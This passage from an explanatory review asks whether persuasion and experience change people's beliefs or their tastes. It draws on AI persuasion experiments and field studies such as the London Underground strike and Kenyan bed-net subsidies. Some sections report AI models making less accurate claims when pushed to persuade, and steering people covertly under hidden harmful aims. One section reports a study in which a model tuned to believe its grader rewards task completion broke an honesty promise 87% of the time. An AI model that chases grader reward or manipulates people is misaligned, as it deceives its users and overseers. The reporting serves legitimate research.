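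Conversation had a smaller advantage when the message addressed the reader's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. In one experiment, 903 believers discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, read one tailored message from it, or chatted with it about something unrelated. On a 0–100 scale, belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. After adjustment for earlier beliefs, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. This suggests that a conversation persuades partly by finding facts that bear on a person's own reasons, which a generic text cannot do.

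*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans who held conspiratorial views of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, run in the days after the event. A five-turn chat reduced those beliefs by 0.38 of a standard deviation, relative to people who either read an ordinary fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. Because this figure compares the chat with both groups, it doesn't show how much the fact sheet achieved by itself.

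### Removing the facts, or everything else

In their other experiment, with 1,290 believers and a GPT-4 model, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The ordinary version, in which the AI argued against the theory with evidence, reduced belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. When the researchers told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, it used much less small talk and sympathy but about as much evidence, and belief fell by 11.6 points. Telling the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies, and belief fell by 13.8 points.

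The effect shrank only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. In that version, belief fell by 3.8 points. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but otherwise relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

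Influence other than information may not account for all of those 3.8 points. If people think the AI knows the subject, its statement that a theory is false is evidence. Some of the fall may also be retest noise, since belief fell by 1.4 points after unrelated chats in the other experiment. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions, so an attempt to persuade could add a few points to the effect of the facts without being detected.

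### When the facts are wrong

A "fact" in these experiments is a claim that someone could check, whether or not it is true. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompts for making the models persuasive. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the claims of the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The false claims may not have helped to persuade people, since another model that was told to make up information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

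*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, across 18,978 conversations on political issues and charitable giving. AI moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit did not isolate the effect of information perfectly, because it also made people feel less understood, but their ratings of how much they had learned fell by more.

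Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that the same ability can also spread false beliefs.

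Learning, in this sense, can include acquiring a false belief. Suppose the music assistant wrongly tells our listener that the jazz channel plays only big bands. The listener switches to jazz because a belief has changed, so this counts as learning, not preference change. But the new choice rests on an error, and a system that serves the listener shouldn't treat it as better informed than the old one. So researchers who find that an AI's claims changed someone's choice still need to check whether those claims were true.

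### Actions that the facts do not explain

Facts seem to matter less for what people do than for what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 participants. People who had talked to the AI about the petition were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

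The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. These strategies included helping people make a concrete plan and getting them to agree to small steps first. In the first experiment, the correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was only 0.05.

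The AI's effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. It probably got them to act on a preference they already had, much as a reminder might. So when people act differently and information explains little of the change, that doesn't necessarily mean the AI changed their tastes.

### Open and hidden aims

If an AI persuades by being trusted, it should persuade less when people know it is meant to change their minds. Costello and colleagues tested this by telling some conspiracy believers about the AI's aim beforehand. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that a fact-based chat with an AI also reduced belief among people who thought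 they were talking to a human expert.

Trust still makes some difference. Across three pooled experiments, Costello and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 2.1-point larger drop in belief. But people with little trust in AI also changed their beliefs considerably.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to everyday advice and varied the AI's aim. Its 1,035 participants picked a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. The model had no hidden aim, a helpful one, or a harmful one such as promoting risky investments. The researchers also varied whether it used the person's profile. Existing automated tests for manipulative language could not predict how far people's beliefs moved. This fits the DeepMind result that more manipulative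 cues often did not increase persuasion. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which an AI with only a covert incentive steered people towards harmful options nearly as well as one using explicit psychological tactics.

### Opinions and tastes

If a conversation has a larger effect than the same facts in writing, something besides those facts influenced the listener. That influence could still work through beliefs. The listener may trust the assistant's judgement that they would enjoy jazz, give more weight to a point because the assistant kept returning to it, or have accepted a false claim that the researchers left out of the written version. None of these would change how much the listener values an evening of jazz once they know what it is like.

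A remainder of zero also does not rule out a change of taste. A description of a jazz club could make someone want a different kind of evening, whether they read it on a card or heard it from an AI.

The outcomes in these experiments are also weak evidence about core preferences. Whether someone thinks a conspiracy theory is true is purely a matter of belief. In the DeepMind finance task, people had to say how to maximise their profit over five years, so their answers mainly reflected what they expected the funds to earn. Support for a policy depends on both values and beliefs about its effects. The supplements came closest to a question of taste, because people had to weigh faster relief against side effects. Even there, a participant who switched might have come to expect fewer groggy mornings, or to mind them less. As with the values of big bands and solo piano, researchers could check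 by asking participants before and after the chat how many groggy mornings they would accept to fall asleep an hour sooner.

Follow-ups also show little sign of lasting changes in taste. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the experiments with expert persuaders. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI had also raised donations to a children's charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. Either forgotten information or a temporary change in what people valued would explain these declines.

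### Editing an AI model's beliefs

Researchers can run a parallel test on AI models, whose beliefs they can edit directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The two motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that described what the grader rewards, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. At first the results were ambiguous because the edited belief affected other beliefs, a problem Haaland and colleagues also warn about. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style may infer that users like it too,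 and adopt the style to please them. To resolve the ambiguity, the researchers trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy to believe the reverse. In a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, without safety training, the first copy broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader during training. Comparing the two copies shows whom the model is trying to please, but the documents can still have side effects. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise far less often than the model had before training on the documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty had made it more salient.

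## Giving people experience of an option they have not tried

Our listener can learn from a message that the jazz channel plays big bands, but they have to listen to find out how much they enjoy an evening of them. Researchers can give people this kind of experience by requiring them to try an option for a while, or by paying part of the cost. They then end the requirement or subsidy and compare people's later choices with those of similar people who were not given the trial. If the two groups still choose differently when they face the same options at the same prices, the trial has had a lasting effect, which could come from knowledge, a habit or a new taste.

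Researchers or an outside event should determine who tries the option. Someone who buys a jazz record unprompted may already have been developing a taste for jazz, so comparing such buyers with people who never bought one would exaggerate the effect of listening.

### Signs of learning and signs of habit

Suppose researchers give 100 pop listeners a free month of jazz. Each listener knows that pop is worth 5 to them and thinks jazz is equally likely to be worth 7 or 1, so their estimate for jazz is 4. After the month, about half have found that jazz is worth 7 and switch to it, while the rest have found that it is worth 1 and go back to pop. The average value they place on jazz is still about 4, as the martingale property implies, but about half of them have changed their choice.

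Now suppose all 100 already knew jazz was worth 4 to them, and a month of listening adds 2 through habit. The average rises to 6 and everyone switches. Researchers should therefore measure how much people value the option as well as what they choose. Learning spreads valuations out, raising some and lowering others, while habit raises them all. But learning can also raise the average if most people had underrated jazz, so researchers look for other signs too.

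| What to look at | If people learned | If people formed a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds most | People with the least experience of the option | People with no current habit, including former users who know the option well |
| A bad experience | Lowers demand | Does not lower demand if use continues |
| Length of the trial | One use can be enough | The effect builds up with repeated use |
| A break after the trial | The effect remains | The effect fades |

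Both learning and preference change can produce these signs. Newcomers lack both knowledge and a habit, so a large effect among them fits either explanation. Former users are more informative because they have little to learn but can form the habit again. A bad experience can create an aversion as well as inform people about the option. One use may not be enough to learn about an option that varies, such as a channel that plays different music every night. An effect can also persist because people keep choosing the option, which maintains the habit. A break in which nobody can use the option would help test for this, but people also forget what they learned, and a changed taste may last as long as knowledge does.

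Free trials of commercial services illustrate two of the signs. *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials* reports a large field experiment with software subscriptions, in which shorter trials won and kept more customers on average. Habit should grow with use, so this result fits learning better than habit formation. Customers who left the software idle for a long stretch at the end of the trial were less likely to subscribe, but they may have lost the habit, forgotten what they had learned or never liked the product. *Try It, You’ll Like It—Or Will You?* considers the risk that a disappointing trial can lose a customer for good, especially while the service is new and still breaks down.

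### The London Underground strike

A strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, forcing many commuters to find another way to work. Every station was open again by the morning of 7 February. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) examined how many commuters did not go back to their old route.

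Transport for London gave them records of journeys from 19 January to 15 February. Most passengers paid with an Oyster card, a rechargeable travel card with a unique number, so the researchers could follow the same card from day to day. They kept 18,113 cards whose holders travelled between 7 and 10 in the morning on every working day outside the strike, and on at least one strike day. They defined each commuter's usual journey by the entry and exit stations that the person had used most often before the strike. Before the strike, commuters made this journey on about 84% of mornings. The researchers then estimated

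Usualᵢₜ = αᵢ + β Afterₜ + γ (Afterₜ × Affectedᵢ) + εᵢₜ

Usual is 1 if commuter i made their usual journey on day t, and 0 otherwise. After is 1 on days after the strike, and Affected is 1 for commuters who had to reroute. αᵢ allows for how regularly each commuter makes their usual journey, β is the change among unaffected commuters, and γ is the additional change among affected commuters.

The records show where a journey began and ended but not where the passenger changed trains, so Larcom and colleagues could not fully identify who had to reroute, and they tried three definitions. They also checked separately whether the 6,946 passengers who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike were making a different one on 14 February.

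| Who counts as affected | Change in the chance of making the usual journey, relative to other commuters | Extra share of strict regulars who had switched |
|---|---|---|
| People who left their usual journey during the strike | −5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| People whose usual entry or exit station closed | −0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| People whose journey time changed by at least 20% | −2.1 points | 1.2 points |

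The 5.4 points are a gap between affected and unaffected commuters. Most affected commuters went back to their old route.

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first definition because it leaves a comparison group that hardly changed its behaviour after the strike, as expected of people who were not disrupted. Under the other two definitions, the comparison group also made its usual journey less often, probably because it included people who had rerouted. But under the first definition, someone who was about to change route anyway, perhaps because of a new job, could count as affected. The second definition avoids this problem because people do not choose whether their station closes, but it misses those who needed to change trains at a closed station. The true effect probably lies between the estimates from these two definitions.

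The best evidence that commuters learned something comes from the Underground map, which distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people take the train between them. For each station, the researchers measured the correlation between real distances to other stations within two kilometres and the distances on the map. A lower correlation meant the map was more distorted around that station. Among commuters whose station had closed, those who used stations in more distorted areas were less likely to return to their usual station, because they had more to learn from being forced off their route. Habit alone would not explain this link, since people should get used to a new route just as quickly where the map is accurate.

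The link was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance when the researchers defined affected commuters by journey time. Distortion also tends to increase with distance from central London, so the link may partly reflect other differences between the suburbs and the centre. A second test gave some evidence of learning. Among people who travelled on a single line, affected commuters seemed more likely to switch if their usual line was slow, and it is hard to know that a line is slow without trying others.

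Larcom and colleagues also argue that two days are too few to form a habit, and that many commuters kept experimenting after the strike. One, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two routes for a while before settling on the new one. However, the records end about a week after the stations reopened, so they can't show whether the effect faded. The strike may also have interrupted an old habit and made people think about their route, without teaching them anything new.

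Commuters learned mainly about the network, such as journey times and crowding, though some may have learned about their own tastes. One told the BBC that the river boat was a great journey and that they expected to take it again. Affected commuters saved an average of only about 20 seconds each way on a 32-minute journey, but a small daily saving adds up over years. Larcom and colleagues calculate that a rational commuter would have left the best untried route untested only if trying it for a day cost them more than £380. They conclude that people experiment too little. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, they suggest that journey-planning apps could encourage travellers to try other routes.

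### Subsidised bed nets in Kenya

A subsidy can persuade people to try a product, but it can also make the full price look unfair. Someone who first got a bed net free may treat zero as the normal price and refuse to pay later, which psychologists call anchoring. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, compared anchoring, which lowers later demand, with learning, which raises it when people like the product.

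The experiment began in 2007 with 1,120 households in six rural areas of western Kenya. Each received a voucher for a new type of net with long-lasting insecticide. Shops did not sell the net outside the experiment, so people had few other chances to try it. Dupas randomly varied the price from zero to $3.80, about twice the daily wage for casual farm work. Nearly all households offered a free net took it, but only 7% of those offered the highest price bought one. A year later, every household in four of the areas could buy a net, or a second one, for $2.30.

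Households that had faced a first-year price of $0.75 or less were 6.8 percentage points more likely to buy a net in the second year than the other households, 13.7% of which bought one. The difference is significant only at the 10% level. But most of the low-price households already owned one of the new nets, which last four to five years, while most of the others did not. A second net is usually less useful than a first, so even equal demand from the two groups would have suggested that trying the net had made the low-price households value it more.

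Surveys also pointed to learning. Among households that had bought the first net, 90% said it was better than other nets they had owned, including 96% of those who had started using it and 70% of those who had not. Two months after purchase, 26% gave its effect on health as a reason for preferring it, and 40% did after a year. A household can find out in a few nights that a net is comfortable, but it takes longer to notice that people are catching malaria less often.

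Dupas fitted a model of both years' purchases to separate learning from anchoring. In the model, a household buys a net if the expected benefit outweighs the price, any displeasure at paying more than the first price, and a random factor. The model also allows for what people hear from neighbours and for the fall in malaria when many neighbours use nets. Experience raised the net's perceived quality by 41%, which had the same effect on demand as a 30% price cut. The estimated effect of anchoring was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the vouchers stated the full price, which may have kept people from thinking of the discounted price as normal.

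The model does not include habit or acquired taste, so any effect of simply getting used to sleeping under the new net would appear as learning. Habit seems a less likely explanation here because 80% of households already owned some kind of net. Also, before they had used the new net themselves, households were 22 percentage points more likely to buy the first one if all their neighbours in the study had received a large subsidy. They may have heard about the net from those neighbours or just copied them.

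Dupas does not expect trials to raise later demand for every health product. A one-time subsidy for chlorine to disinfect water, for example, would probably make little difference to later purchases. Chlorine makes water taste bad, and a bottle lasts only about a month, so a family will notice the taste before it can see any health benefit. Deworming medicine can make children nauseous for a few days. In an earlier programme in Kenya, Kremer and Miguel found that take-up fell from 75% to 19% after a small fee was introduced. Some readers took this as evidence that people felt entitled to free treatment, while Dupas suggests that the free period may have taught families that the treatment was not worth it for them. The programme had no comparison group that faced the fee without first having free treatment, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

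### Four weeks without Facebook

People can also try going without something they already use. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time on activities such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and their reported well-being rose. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the control group did and put a lower monetary value on it.

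People who spent four weeks off Facebook may have learned that they needed it less than they thought. They had used Facebook a lot but perhaps had little recent experience of life without it, so the break could have corrected their beliefs about what that was like. But if regular use creates a desire for more use, the break would also have weakened that desire. Both explanations predict that people would use Facebook less and value it less afterwards.

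The rise in well-being shows that people had something to learn from the break, but it doesn't show that they learned it. They may have felt better partly because the urge to check Facebook had weakened. The persistence of the effect is also ambiguous. If a weakened habit was the cause, use should climb gradually as going back to Facebook rebuilds the habit. But someone who goes back for only a few minutes a day might settle into a new, weaker habit. The break also left people knowing less about the news and holding less polarised political views, so political content on Facebook may have become less interesting to them.

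To separate learning from a weakened habit, researchers could ask people beforehand how they expect to feel after four weeks without Facebook. If people learned, use should fall most among those who found the break more pleasant than they had predicted. Researchers could also recruit people who had taken a similar break before and then returned to heavy use. These people would have less to learn from another break, but their habit could weaken again.

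### Discovered preferences and options that people never try

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have stable and consistent preferences but do not know them at first. In an unfamiliar situation they choose impulsively and contradict themselves. With practice, incentives and feedback, their choices come to reflect the preferences they had all along.

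The hypothesis predicts that feedback should make choices more consistent. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices between gambles that contradicts the standard theory of rational choice. The pattern became less common over repeated rounds when participants saw the outcomes of their gambles, but not when they only repeated the choices. This suggests that people need new experience, not just practice at answering, to choose more consistently.

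Many psychologists reject the hypothesis that experience helps people discover stable preferences they already have. They argue that people construct preferences when they have to choose. Greater consistency after experience doesn't settle the dispute, because constructed preferences can also become stable. The discovery hypothesis is also hard to refute, since its defenders can say that anyone who remains inconsistent needs more experience.

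Experimenters can avoid this dispute by assigning participants their tastes, as Delaney and colleagues did with made-up fruits. Participants could always buy "bread", whose value they knew, or try fruits whose value they could only guess. Among participants given 10 rounds, 16% tried every good, compared with 50% of those given 20. Only 26% and 58%, respectively, tried every good worth more than bread.

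About a third of participants had tried every good that seemed better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. Their beliefs gave them no reason to look further, so they could have kept making the same choices indefinitely.

Delaney and colleagues' explanation is that a participant who buys an unknown fruit gives up the best alternative in that round and benefits later only if the fruit turns out to be good. As their theory predicts, participants with fewer rounds or smaller budgets tried fewer goods. Participants were also less likely to try a good if it rarely appeared, if the other goods were attractive, or if their first guess of its value was low.

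People who underestimate a good may never buy it and so never discover their mistake, whereas people who overestimate it buy it and find out. Underestimates therefore last longer, and we should expect people who have to try something they have long avoided to be pleasantly surprised more often than disappointed. This means a forced trial can raise average demand even if nobody forms a habit or changes their taste.

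### Familiar and unfamiliar music

A 2026 laboratory experiment used real music instead of assigned values. In each of 50 rounds, participants chose one of four styles, heard a one-minute extract selected for them, and rated it on a ten-point scale. Sixty-eight participants chose among familiar styles (pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues), while 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which they were unlikely to know. Participants had a reason to rate carefully because they later received a recording of tracks they had heard, chosen using their ratings.

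If people were learning their tastes, they should have sampled widely at first and then concentrated on what they liked. Both groups did this. The experimenters measured concentration by squaring each style's share of a person's choices and adding the results, which gives 0.25 if the person chooses all four styles equally and 1 if they always choose the same one. The average rose from 0.42 in the first 12 rounds to 0.54 in the next 13 with familiar music, and from 0.29 to 0.37 with unfamiliar music. Neither group's choices became more concentrated after that.

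People continued to explore, especially when the music was unfamiliar. According to the experimenters' model, participants chose something other than the style they should have expected to enjoy most in 61.5% of unfamiliar rounds and 44.7% of familiar ones. Not all of this was learning, because people also grew tired of what they had been hearing. The experimenters described the ratings with this equation:

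Rating = taste for the style + α / (1 + n) + variation between pieces

Here n is the number of times the person has chosen the style so far, and the taste for the style is fixed. If α is positive, ratings fall with repetition, as they do when people become satiated. If α is negative, ratings rise with repetition, as they would if listening made people like the style more. The average estimate was positive for both familiar and unfamiliar music. There was therefore no sign that fifty minutes of listening created a taste on average, although satiation could have hidden a small increase in liking.

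Participants in the familiar group liked classical music and jazz more, and pop and rock less, than the experimenters' measure of their earlier expectations implied. The experimenters inferred those expectations from how often people said they listened to each style, and did not ask what they expected to enjoy. The greater liking for classical music and jazz looks like the correction of a pessimistic error, but it may not be. Someone might rarely listen to jazz because their friends dislike it, while knowing that they enjoy it themselves.

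### When experience both teaches and creates a taste

The main objection to trials is that the same experience can reveal a taste or create one. If a listener values jazz at 4 before a free month of it and at 7 afterwards, they may have been disposed to like it that much all along, or the month may have trained them to. The higher value may last equally long in both cases.

Ratings during the trial can help separate learning from change. If jazz was worth 7 to the listener all along, they should enjoy it at about 7 from the first evenings, and only their expectations should change. If the month of listening created the taste, their enjoyment should start near 4 and rise. Researchers would need to vary the records and average over many listeners, because one evening's music may be better than another's. They would also need to allow for satiation, which could hide the rise.

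A gradual rise in enjoyment could still come from either learning or a change in taste. After two weeks, the listener may start to notice harmonies they had missed at first. If they always valued such harmonies, they have learned something about the music. But they may have heard the harmonies from the start and come to value them more, which would be a change in taste. Before and after the month, researchers could test whether the listener can tell apart pairs of short passages that differ in only one harmony. A listener who could already do so on the first day, but enjoys the music more by the end, is more likely to have acquired a taste.

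Researchers can also provide the facts and the experience separately. During the Underground strike, people had to travel a new route to learn about it. Researchers could instead give some commuters an accurate map and journey times, have others travel the new route, and leave a third group alone. If as many people switched after seeing the map and times as after travelling the route, there would be little reason to think that travelling it had created a taste for it. If only the travellers switched, they might have acquired a taste for the route, or learned something that the map left out, such as how pleasant the walk from the station is.

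This comparison works less well for jazz, which people have to hear. Researchers can instead give some listeners one evening of jazz and others a month, followed by a break for everyone. If one evening has nearly as much effect as a month and the effect lasts through the break, habit is probably not the cause. But the first evening could have created the taste, and the listener would then give jazz the same 7 as someone who had always had the taste. To check, researchers could predict the first rating from the listener's earlier ratings of other music with similar rhythms and instruments. If the predicted rating is also 7, the listener probably had the taste before the trial.

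## Repeating earlier choices and restoring earlier conditions

Instead of giving a person a new message or trial, researchers can repeat the original choice with the same options on the same terms. Suppose our listener chose pop on Monday and jazz on Wednesday. On Friday, researchers offer them both channels again, at the same hour and the same price. A listener who pressed the wrong button on Wednesday will probably go back to pop. If they choose jazz again, a slip becomes less likely, and something lasting has probably changed. It could be their taste, or it could be something they learned that the researchers didn't observe, such as how much they enjoyed the friend's record. Repetition alone can separate a lasting change from noise, but researchers have to add something to the design to separate learning from preference change.

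### Subtracting retest noise

Researchers can measure retest noise by asking the same question twice within a short time. Suppose 100 listeners choose between pop and jazz, and 12 of them choose differently when asked again an hour later. In a second group of the same size, 30 choose differently when asked again after a month. The retest noise is 12%, and the change rate is 18 percentage points higher after a month.

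The share of listeners whose preference switched is a little higher than 18%, because a mistake can also hide a switch. If mistakes are independent and all listeners are equally prone to them,

Observed reversals = (1 − s) × r + s × (1 − r)

Here r is the retest noise and s is the share of listeners who now prefer the other option. A listener whose preference stayed the same gives two different answers if exactly one of them is a mistake, which happens at rate r. A listener whose preference switched gives the same answer twice at that same rate. Solving for s gives

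s = (0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12) = 0.24

About 24 of the 100 listeners now prefer the other option. They account for about 21 of the 30 reversals, and noise accounts for the other 9. With groups this small, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points.

If people are asked again after an hour, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes noise look rarer than it is. After a week, some of them will have heard some jazz, which could change their answer. Being asked once can also affect the second answer.

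One repeated choice is weak evidence about a single listener. Retest noise of 12% means that about 6% of answers are mistakes, so a listener who still prefers pop will occasionally choose jazz. If the mistakes are independent, they would do so three times in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts. But a tiring week could affect all three answers, so researchers should spread the repeats out.

### Crossing repetition with feedback

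One way to detect learning is to have two groups repeat the same choices but show only one group the outcomes. Noise, practice and boredom should affect both groups. If choices shift only in the group that sees the outcomes, people in that group probably learned something from them.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) used this design in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, the experiment that Delaney and colleagues cite. In each of 15 rounds, 52 participants made two related choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. The first choice might be between €30 for certain and an 80% chance of €40, and the second between a 25% chance of €30 and a 20% chance of €40. The chances of winning in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first. Under the standard theory of rational choice, someone who prefers the safer gamble in one choice should also prefer it in the other. Many people break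 this rule, often by taking the certain €30 and then the 20% chance of €40.

Half of the participants saw how their gambles turned out. In Van de Kuilen and Wakker's published raw choices, this group broke the rule in 47% of the first five rounds and 28% of the last five. In the group without feedback, the rate rose from 63% to 67%. Noise cannot explain that persistence, because people choosing at random would break the rule only half the time. Two participants without feedback made the same inconsistent pair of choices in all 15 rounds.

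Both groups had the same practice, so seeing the outcomes probably caused the improvement. Participants already knew the odds, so they may have learned how they felt about the results, such as how much they minded losing a gamble they had been likely to win. But the groups were small and differed from the start. In the first round, 12 of the 26 people with feedback broke the rule, compared with 18 of the 26 without it.

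The improvement could also reflect a growing taste for risk. In the feedback group, the share of rounds in which people took the riskier gamble both times rose from 34% to 48%, while the share in which they took the safer one both times rose only from 19% to 23%. Someone who came to enjoy risk would become more consistent without learning anything.

Expecting feedback can make people take more risks before they have seen any outcomes. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between a sure amount and a gamble, with feedback in some blocks of ten choices and not in others. Feedback increased risk-taking but did not help people choose the option with the higher average payoff. When the researchers announced at the start of each block whether feedback would follow, people took more risks in the feedback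 blocks from the first choice. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute this to curiosity about the result and, when people would also see what the other option would have paid, to fear of regret. Such anticipation would not explain why violations kept falling over Van de Kuilen and Wakker's later rounds, but researchers should still check whether an effect of feedback begins before the first outcome.

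People can also learn from outcomes without becoming more consistent. Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, asked 63 students to bet on the colour of balls from an urn whose contents they did not know. The sure-thing principle holds that if two bets pay the same when a blue ball comes up, that payment should not affect the choice between them. Students who saw each draw estimated on average that 54% of the balls were blue, close to the true 60%, while students who saw no draws estimated 36%. Yet those who saw the draws broke the principle about as often at the end as at the beginning. Violations fell modestly in the other group, who could only think about their choices. Measuring violations alone would therefore have missed what the first group learned.

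### When a sequence of choices fits discovery

Researchers who have only a list of choices and their dates can still check whether preference discovery could have produced those choices. *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2024) gives the conditions the choices must meet. It uses the example of travellers who are new to Indian food and learn how much they like a dish by ordering it.

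| Meal | First traveller orders | Second traveller orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paneer, over dahl and dosa | Paneer, over dosa |
| 2 | Dahl, over paneer | Dahl, over dosa |
| 3 | Paneer, over dosa | Paneer, over dahl and dosa |
| 4 | Dahl, over dosa | Dahl, over paneer |

Both travellers make the same four choices from the same four menus, but in a different order. The first traveller orders paneer over dahl before trying either, then dahl over paneer at the second meal. This reversal could be part of discovering which dish the traveller prefers, because the traveller never chooses between the two again after trying both. The second traveller has tried both dishes before the third meal, then orders paneer over dahl at the third and dahl over paneer at the fourth. Discovery can't explain this reversal if one taste is enough to know a dish.

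The basic condition requires a single ranking to fit all the choices in which a person picks something they have tried before, ignoring any untried options on the menu. Ferreira and Gravel add a stricter condition for people who start with expectations about each dish. Suppose a third traveller orders paneer, which they have tried, over dahl, which they have not. They then order dahl over dosa when both are new, and finally order dosa, still new, over paneer. They never reverse a choice between two dishes they know, but no ranking of expectations and experiences can put paneer above dahl, dahl above dosa and dosa above paneer. Of the conditions for people who don't plan ahead, the strictest assumes that they expect the same from every untried dish.

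People who know what will be on later menus need a separate test. They may try a dish now because they can order it again if they like it, or avoid a tempting one because they fear they won't be able to resist it later.

These conditions can rule out discovery but can't confirm it. A listener who moves from pop to jazz and stays there passes, whether they discovered a taste or acquired one. They would fail only if, after trying both, they chose pop over jazz on one occasion and jazz over pop on another. The conditions also don't allow for noise. A listener with fixed tastes who makes mistakes in 6% of choices has a 73% chance of failing at least once in 20 choices between the two channels. Researchers could relax the assumption that one try is enough, but if they allow enough tries, any sequence of choices will pass.

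### Impatience for immediate rewards

A repeated question can also differ from the original in how soon the person will get what they choose. Someone may plan on Monday to save money on Friday, but then spend it. This may be because they find immediate rewards especially tempting, as they would have on Monday, or because they became less patient during the week.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated these possibilities with three questions. The participants were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who met every week and could easily collect payments. Each question asked them to choose between $100 and various amounts, from $99 to $110, paid a week later. The amount at which they became willing to wait measured their impatience. In week 0, they answered one question about payments that day or in week 1, and another about payments in week 4 or week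 5. In week 4, they answered the second question again, with the $100 now available immediately. A coin toss decided whether their earlier or later answer about weeks 4 and 5 would count, so they had a reason to take both seriously.

The table gives an invented example of each type of student, with the smallest later payment they would wait for, and the share of the 117 students of that type.

| Type of student | Week 0, $100 now | Week 0, $100 in week 4 | Week 4, $100 now | Share |
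|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patience throughout | $103 | $103 | $103 | 35% |
| Keeps to the plan, though patience depends on the date | $104 | $102 | $102 | 13% |
| Patience shifts between week 0 and week 4 | $102 | $102 | $104 | 21% |
| Treats immediate rewards differently | $104 | $102 | $104 | 10% |
| Gives three different answers | $104 | $102 | $106 | 21% |

In week 4, 52% of students chose differently from what they had planned. Only 12 students treated immediate rewards differently from distant ones while giving the same answer to the repeated question about $100 now, and only 3 of those 12 were more impatient for immediate money. Another 25 students treated immediate and distant rewards alike on the same day but had changed by week 4. Researchers who compared only the plans with the choices might have attributed the changes to the temptation of immediate money.

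The two questions about $100 now, asked four weeks apart, make up a repeat probe, and 55% of students answered them differently. Ignoring differences of $1 lowers that figure to 43% and raises the share who kept to their plan from 48% to 60%. These shifts show how much the results depend on what counts as a reversal, although the $1 allowance does not measure retest noise.

Some of these students may not have changed their tastes. Halevy suggests that some were short of cash. Of the 25 students who always took the immediate $100 in one of the lists, only 4 gave the same answer in both weeks. Others may have doubted that the experimenters would pay, or expected to miss a class later in the term. A student who stopped doubting the experimenters would become more willing to wait because of this new belief, with no change in how much they valued money now or later.

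### News between a plan and its revision

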